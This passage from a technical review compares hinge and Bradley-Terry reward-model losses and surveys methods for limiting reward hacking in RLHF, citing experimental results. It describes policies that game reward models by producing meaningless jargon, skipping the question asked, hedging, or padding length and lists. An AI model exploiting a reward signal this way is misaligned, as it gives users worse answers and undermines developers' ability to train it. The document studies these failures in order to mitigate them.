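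This is an extreme case, and Razin and colleagues don't recommend inaccurate reward models. They prove that at almost every level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy.

### Tests with trained reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss and varied the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy's own responses. For the remaining prompts, they used the original UltraFeedback responses.

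They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own responses | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own responses | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
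| 25% own responses | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% own responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and sometimes reversed.

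After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the increase in the true reward. This negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately weakened model, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase in the true reward best, with a correlation of 0.94.

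Variance was less closely linked to true quality in four variations of the experiment, which used a 1-billion-parameter policy and changed its initial training, the source of the true reward or the method of normalisation. Its correlation with the gain in true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41, while its correlation with the gain in training reward was still 0.66 to 0.94. Each figure is based on only a handful of reward models. High variance therefore seems to help the policy increase the training reward, which may not reflect what people want.

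In tests with four public reward models, higher reward variance did not always lead to a larger gain in true reward. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance, 0.549, and produced the largest gain in its own reward, 0.474, but the true reward rose by only 0.108. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance, 0.405, and raised the true reward by 0.176.

### Why a larger margin isn't enough

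Wider score gaps mean higher variance, but these results don't show that a larger hinge margin m speeds up learning, because Razin and colleagues first put all the reward models on the same scale. For each model, they scored 10 responses to each of 500 prompts, subtracted the mean of all 5,000 scores and divided by their standard deviation. If a larger m only doubled every score, none of the variances in the table would change.

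The total variance after this step is 1, so each figure is the share of score variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. This share is about 63% for the model trained entirely on the policy's own responses and 26% for the true reward. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which the baseline removes. Neither pairwise loss limits these differences, so they can make up most of the variance.

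In preliminary experiments, multiplying the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends. Razin and colleagues warn that when the reward variance is low, noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise too. They suggest encouraging larger margins during reward-model training, but leave testing this to future work. To help, a larger margin would have to change the relative spacing of the scores for the policy's responses, rather than just stretch all the scores.

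Training the reward model on pairs of the policy's own responses instead of UltraFeedback's, with the same loss, doubled the reward variance from 0.314 to 0.630. This way of separating the policy's responses has better evidence behind it than raising m, but it lowered accuracy on the UltraFeedback responses by 13 points.

The policy's slow training with the perfectly accurate reward model also depends on the algorithm. The reward model's score gaps were 1,000 times too small on half of the prompts, and RLOO preserves that difference in scale. GRPO would largely cancel it by dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, so the slowdown is a concern mainly for algorithms that don't do this.

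### Good responses and mediocre ones

The policy can get stuck later in training even when variance is high at the start. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, studies what happens when the policy is much more likely to produce a mediocre response than the best one. In the paper's simplest setting, a response's logit (its score before the softmax) grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage.

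Suppose the policy produces the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones the rest of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the advantages of the best and mediocre responses are 1.44 and 1.24. Multiplying each advantage by the response's probability gives growth rates of 0.014 and 0.37. The mediocre response grows about 26 times as fast, and the policy may settle on it. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, its growth rate becomes slightly negative and the policy moves directly towards the best one.

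Shang and colleagues prove that settling on the mediocre response can delay the policy for an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start. GRPO's division wouldn't fix this, because it rescales both advantages by the same factor.

They found a similar effect with GRPO when Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both.

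These results suggest that hinge loss's upper plateau does more harm than its lower one. A response that scores below the policy's average usually loses probability anyway, so an error in how far below average it scores matters little. Flattening the scores of bad responses is therefore mostly safe, unless the policy is so weak that all of its responses are on the lower plateau, as with a saturated discriminator. But if mediocre and excellent responses are both on the upper plateau, with scores close to 1, the policy gains little reward by shifting from mediocre responses to excellent ones.

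Cross-entropy can leave an excellent response further ahead than hinge loss does, but not necessarily. Reward models also make errors that neither loss controls. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and tried to predict which reward model would produce the largest true gain. They developed a version of ranking accuracy that ignores errors on pairs whose rejected response scores below the policy's average. This version usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, but no version had a correlation above 0.4.

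### Saturated scores in translation

In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often machine translations receive the highest possible reward score. Their judges are language models that write an assessment and then give a score on a fixed scale. The table shows the share of translations that received the top score, as a range across seven test sets.

| Judge | Scoring one translation at a time | Scoring the whole group together |
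|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2–64.0% | 22.0–39.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.6–47.4% | 3.4–13.1% |

If 64% of translations get the top score and the scores are independent, all four translations in a group will tie at the top 17% of the time. At 39.6%, they will tie there 2.5% of the time. The real shares are probably higher, because translations of the same easy sentence tend to do well together. When all four tie, each gets an advantage of zero, even if one is clearly better.

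Yang and colleagues also tracked scores while a translation policy trained with GRPO. A judge that scored one translation at a time soon gave nearly every translation close to the maximum score. Their joint judge's scores rose more slowly and stayed below the maximum. For stability, they dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation and scaled the rewards to between 0 and 0.1.

The ceiling here comes from the fixed scale, not from hinge loss. The paper's Bradley-Terry model, built from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, has no maximum score. It ranked 62.1% of pairs correctly on average, compared with 48.6% for the judge that scored translations separately and 64.4% for the joint judge. This accuracy measure counts a tie as an error when one translation is better, so saturation lowers it. Clipping a hinge-trained model's scores at the margin would create the same kind of ceiling.

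### When the choice of loss reaches the policy

Changing the loss can alter the scores in several ways, and each method responds to only some of them.

| Change in the scores | Best-of-n | GRPO with division | Dr. GRPO and RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses swap places | Can change the choice | Changes the update | Changes the update |
| Every score doubles | No effect | No effect | Mainly weakens the KL penalty |
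| Every score doubles on some prompts only | No effect | No effect | Gives those prompts more weight |
| Good responses bunch together in the same order | No effect | Changes the update | Changes the update |

Raising a hinge margin from 1 to 2 often does little more than double the scores. GRPO cancels the doubling completely, and with the other algorithms a developer can largely cancel it by doubling β. Hinge loss is most likely to change what the policy learns by bunching the scores of good responses together, because no later rescaling can restore the distance between them.

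The information about preference strength that a reward model learns from cross-entropy is most useful with Dr. GRPO and RLOO, which let a strong preference on one prompt outweigh weak preferences on others. Standard GRPO removes part of that benefit before the policy update. A developer choosing between two trained reward models can check whether the choice matters with little compute, by sampling about ten responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the policy, scoring them with both models and computing the advantages as the training algorithm would. If the two sets of advantages are nearly the same, switching reward models will make little difference at the start of training, even if the raw scores are very different.

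## Reward hacking: limiting scores in the loss or after training

Two reward models that give the same advantages at the start of training can still have different effects later, because the policy begins to write responses unlike any in the reward models' training data. If some of these responses score highly without being good, the policy learns to produce them, which is reward hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from chatbots trained on raw Bradley-Terry scores. One user wanted slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, and the chatbot produced a nearly meaningless string of technical and celestial terms. Another wanted to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, but the chatbot described the Caribbean's beaches at length and never mentioned prices.

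Very high scores seem to be the least trustworthy. If a policy's response scores Δ higher than one from the starting model, the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer it is σ(Δ). Fu and colleagues found that this probability tracked an outside judge's preferences up to about 0.8 (Δ ≈ 1.4) and became unreliable above that.

Hinge loss appears to offer some protection against reward hacking. It stops pushing the two scores in a training pair apart once they differ by the margin m, so a hinge-trained reward model might produce fewer extreme scores for the policy to exploit.

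### Hinge loss doesn't cap the scores of new responses

The margin in a hinge loss doesn't limit the score of a response the policy writes later. Suppose the better answer in every training pair has two more bullet points than the worse one. A weight of 0.5 per bullet point gives every pair a score gap of 1, so a hinge loss with a margin of 1 falls to zero and training stops. An answer with 40 bullet points would then score 20 points more than an answer with none. With cross-entropy, the weight might grow to 1.5 and the difference to 60 points, but under both losses the score rises with every bullet point the policy adds.

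The smaller weight helps a little, but only in the way a stronger KL penalty would. Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced reward hacking, and a developer can do that with a Bradley-Terry model too. To cap the scores, a developer has to clip them, as Xu and Karamouzas did, or pass them through a bounded function.

Hinge loss might still rank unfamiliar responses more reliably. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training reward models from four base models, with four random seeds each, on 51,200 pairs. ArmoRM's scores stood in for human judgement. The hardest test used new prompts, with responses from language models that had written none of the training data. The table shows Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The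 last column shows results for the Bradley-Terry loss with an added penalty.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Hinge | Bradley-Terry with batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.611 |

Hinge did slightly better than Bradley-Terry with both Llama models and slightly worse with both Qwen models. At worst, it scored 0.018 lower, which means it misordered about one more pair in a hundred. When the prompts and response sources were familiar, hinge was 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points less accurate than Bradley-Terry with all four base models.

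### Reshaping the scores after training

The alternative is to keep the Bradley-Terry loss and transform the scores just before policy training. The transformation affects every response the policy generates, however unusual, whereas a margin affects only the training pairs. Developers can also adjust the transformation without retraining the reward model, and the original scores still reflect how strong each preference is.

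The table shows how much extra reward the policy gets for raising a response's score by 1, when a reference response to the same prompt scores 0. Clipping here replaces any score above 5 with 5.

| Rise in score | Raw | Clipped at 5 | Log-sigmoid, log σ(s) | Sigmoid, σ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to −6 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| −2 to −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.814 | 0.150 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.186 | 0.150 |
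| 6 to 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With raw scores, a rise from 6 to 7 adds as much reward as a rise from 1 to 2. Clipping at 5 removes the reward for the higher rise but leaves scores below 5 unchanged, although the reward model may already be unreliable in that range. The sigmoid gives 96 times as much reward for the lower rise as for the higher one. It is also nearly flat for very low scores, so a policy that starts far below the reference would learn slowly, as happens with a saturated discriminator. The log-sigmoid avoids this problem. If a bad response has a higher raw score than a good one, none of these functions can reverse their order.

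### The log-sigmoid transformation

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the log-sigmoid from a definition of what policy training should achieve. The paper calls a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a response is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's score and r_ref is the reference's.

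The trained policy should then behave like the starting model would if it produced only good responses. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities should be proportional to π_ref·σ(r − r_ref). Training with a KL penalty leads to a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(u/β), where u is the reward. When β is 1, the two match if

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Other values of β make the preference for good responses stronger or weaker.

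Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's odds relative to the first by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such responses apart, and people might hardly notice the difference. Their derivation requires score gaps to be log-odds. Developers could apply the same function to hinge scores, but its output would not be the logarithm of a probability.

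For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on that prompt. Subtracting the reference gives each prompt's scores a meaningful zero point. When Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference, results were worse than with raw scores. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference.

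They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at several KL strengths, on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two models judged the responses. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and the other was a different PaLM 2 model that compared responses directly. With both judges, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than raw scores at every distance from the starting model, so its effect was not just that of a stronger KL penalty. Policies trained on raw scores also relied more on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

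The transformation also changes the result of adding two rewards. Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of beating each of the references for helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw log-odds sum to 4.39 for both responses. Adding log-sigmoids amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the lopsided one.

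### A reward between 0 and 1

Fu and colleagues use the probability σ(r − r_ref) itself as the reward and call the method Preference as Reward (PAR). The reference responses come from the starting model, so training begins near the steepest part of the sigmoid. They average over ten references by default, but a single reference worked about as well.

Fu and colleagues argue for a bounded reward mainly because very large rewards can destabilize PPO's critic, a second network trained to predict future reward. PPO uses the critic's predictions as a baseline when it computes advantages, so the advantages can become unstable too. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a discount factor. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is one million, so the theorem explains little. The fact that a reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25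 is simpler and supports their argument better.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the results. The table shows how some of the methods did after one pass through the data. Win rates are against the starting model and corrected for length, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Reward | Win rate (%) | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
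| Starting model | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because the ceiling rose along with the policy's average score. In a separate test, fixed ceilings reduced reward hacking. The closest method in the comparison to limiting scores through the loss was an L2 penalty during reward-model training, which also ended with a win rate of 0.0%.

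Min-max rescaling is linear, yet it did nearly as well as PAR in the first pass through the data, so gradual saturation wasn't essential at that stage. In a second pass, the win rate of min-max rescaling declined while PAR's stayed high. The KL penalty in these experiments was weak, with a coefficient of 0.005, so part of PAR's advantage may come from shrinking the reward relative to the penalty. Wang and colleagues address this possibility better by making their comparison at several KL strengths.

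Fu and colleagues also tested four base models on Anthropic's helpfulness data. With PPO and raw scores, the win rate of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma fell to zero, while PAR kept training stable. The win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama also collapsed with raw scores but stayed above 60% with PAR. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved gradually with both. To check the automatic judge, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses. One favoured the PAR policy in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

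The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Llama's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR. Qwen3 finished slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with PAR (81%). Fu and colleagues point out that GRPO has no critic to destabilise. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which may undo some of the saturation by magnifying the small gaps that the sigmoid leaves between high scores.

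PAR mainly gave developers more time to stop training before quality fell. It did little to raise the policy's peak win rate.

### Merging scores that are too close to tell apart

A ceiling on scores can't correct errors in the middle of the scale. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is about reward models that give equally good answers different scores. When a prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one Skywork reward model gives Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who didn't win one, gets −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

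Reward hacking can occur even when a reward model ranks every better answer above every worse one. Suppose each step in quality adds 1 to the score, and an irrelevant feature such as tone shifts it up or down by just under 0.5 at most. A better answer still always scores higher. But if the shifts are spread evenly across that range, two equally good answers differ by more than 0.1 about 81% of the time, so the policy can raise its reward by changing only its tone.

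Viswanathan and colleagues replace the scores with whole-number ranks:

1. They run the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of its internal units, to estimate how uncertain the score is.
2. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, they calculate the probability that the scores differ by less than a set amount.
3. They group responses so that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a group.
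4. They rank the groups by average score and use the rank as the reward.

For the Skywork models, the set amount is 10 and the threshold is 0.8. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, responses scoring 5 and 8 have a 99% probability of being within 10 points of each other, so they merge. For responses scoring 5 and 14, the probability is 64%, so they stay separate, but their rewards differ by 1 instead of 9. Merged responses get exactly the same reward, so GRPO has no small differences between them to magnify, whereas hinge-trained scores that bunch near a margin still differ slightly.

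Merging can also erase real differences. On a set of questions with several correct answers, merging raised the share of equally good pairs that the Skywork model scored as ties from 42.4% to 52.5%, but lowered the share of unequal pairs it separated correctly from 99.2% to 97.4%. For another model, GRM, the share of equally good pairs scored as ties rose from 41.4% to 78.5%, while the share of unequal pairs separated correctly fell from 97.0% to 82.6%.

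To test reward hacking, the team built preference data with a known flaw. Most pairs favoured the response that followed the instructions, but the rest favoured responses with hedging words such as "possibly", whether or not they were correct. When hedging pairs made up 20% of the data, the policy trained on raw scores increasingly hedged and got worse at following instructions. Discretised rewards largely prevented this. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%, perhaps because the bonus for hedging then lay well within the ordinary range of scores.

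They also used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama with four public reward models and two KL penalty strengths, and measured its accuracy on three benchmarks with checkable answers. Discretising improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they counted the other 14 as unchanged. This standard was lenient, since the unchanged results included a fall in average MATH accuracy from 51.6% to 33.4% with one Skywork reward model, where one failed run had raised the standard deviation to 28.3 points. With GRM and the weaker KL penalty, discretising raised MATH accuracy from 39.5% to 45.9%, still below the starting model's 47.2%.

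### Stabilising Bradley-Terry training

Hong and colleagues change how the reward model trains but keep the Bradley-Terry loss. They start by writing a score as

‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ,

where w is the weights of the scoring layer, h is the model's last internal state (its hidden state) and ψ is the angle between them. They found that ‖w‖ stayed close to its initial value of 1. Training therefore had to widen the gaps by changing the hidden states, and the distance between preferred and rejected states grew and became more uneven. Hong and colleagues argue that the resulting spread in ‖h‖ is the main reason reward models fail on new responses.

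Their measurements support only part of this argument. In their plot for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ‖h‖ lies between about 174 and 186. At a fixed angle, the longest hidden state would produce a score only 7% larger than the shortest, so most of the variation in scores must come from the angle.

Their remedy adds λ times the square of each batch's average score to the loss. The derivative of this penalty is the same for every score in the batch, although they describe it as a restraint on extreme scores and give a formula in which each score's gradient is proportional to that score. A batch with scores of 10, 2, −3 and −9 has an average of zero and incurs no penalty. Because batches are random, the penalty also mildly discourages the average score of a pair from varying between prompts, which neither pairwise loss does.

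The penalty produced the highest τ with all four base models in the earlier table. Adding single-item cross-entropy to the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushed scores further apart, gave a lower τ than plain Bradley-Terry with all four. However, Xie and colleagues found no gain from a similar centring penalty in their Gemma experiment.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, a penalty weight λ of 0.01 raised accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and the overall score barely changed.

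Hong and colleagues then trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policies with RLOO. ArmoRM's scores for the policy stopped improving in the second half of training with the plain Bradley-Terry model, but kept rising with the penalty. In a second experiment with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 8.41% to 9.02%, a gain of 0.6 percentage points, or 7% in the relative terms the paper uses. It also cut the average response length by 39%, which is a more striking sign of reduced reward hacking. However, the plain reward model in this experiment was another team's published version, so the penalty may not have been the only difference.

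### How easily an update could change direction

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model unchanged and adjust how much each response counts in policy training. They assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which train the policy to produce responses it should avoid. For each response, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model that would flip the sign of the response's advantage.

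They consider changes only to w, the weights of the scoring layer. When the baseline is the group's average score, a response's advantage is A = w·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average hidden state. Changing w by a vector of length d changes the advantage by at most d × ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can flip its sign therefore has length

|A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 2, but their distances from the average hidden state are 4 and 40. The smallest change that would reverse the sign of the advantage has a length of 0.5 for the first response and 0.05 for the second, so the second advantage is more fragile. Ono and colleagues suggest that verbose or formulaic responses often get high rewards that are fragile in this way.

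Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/(flip distance). When ε is 0.1, the first advantage falls from 2 to 1.6 and the second becomes −2, so the policy learns to avoid that response. They set ε separately for each batch so that a chosen share of the advantages (40% in one experiment) changes sign.

The training margin m is the score gap that the loss requires between two responses in a training pair, whereas a flip distance is a change in the reward model's weights, calculated for the policy's own responses during policy training. A response can lead by far more than m and still have a fragile advantage if its hidden state is unusual. Doubling w doubles every score gap, which may be enough to meet a larger margin, but it doesn't change SignCert-PO's multipliers because ε and the flip distances double too.

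The table shows how often a judge preferred the policy's responses to human-written reference responses. Dr. GRPO is the same training without the multipliers.

| Task and policy | Starting model (%) | Dr. GRPO (%) | SignCert-PO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 60.0 ± 2.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 66.0 ± 1.9 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | 72.0 ± 4.2 |
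| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 91.2 ± 0.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 48.6 ± 2.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 ± 4.0 | 50.8 ± 3.4 |

The gain was largest for the smallest Pythia model and absent for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen on summaries, where a rival method reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO helped most when preference data was scarce. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses fell towards 50% with Dr. GRPO but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO. The method didn't replace the KL penalty, since quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO when the penalty's coefficient, β, was only 0.001.

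The model used as the judge in these experiments had also labelled the reward model's training pairs, and the team used its verdicts to choose the settings for every method. A developer without such a judge would probably see smaller gains. The calculation also ignores changes to the rest of the reward model, although flip distances still had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how stable the signs were under random changes to all its weights.

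### The missing policy comparison

No study seems to have trained policies on both hinge and Bradley-Terry reward models and then compared the policies using an independent measure of quality. Liu and colleagues compared their eight losses only by the accuracy of the reward models. Hong and colleagues came closest, because they trained hinge reward models and ran policy training in the same study. However, they used only the plain and penalised Bradley-Terry models as rewards. Yao and colleagues judged the answers of policies trained with hinge loss, but those policies had no separate reward model to hack.

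A useful experiment would combine each loss with both raw and bounded scores and tune the KL penalty separately for each of the four combinations. If hinge loss reduced reward hacking with raw scores but made no difference with bounded ones, developers could get the same protection by keeping Bradley-Terry and bounding its scores.
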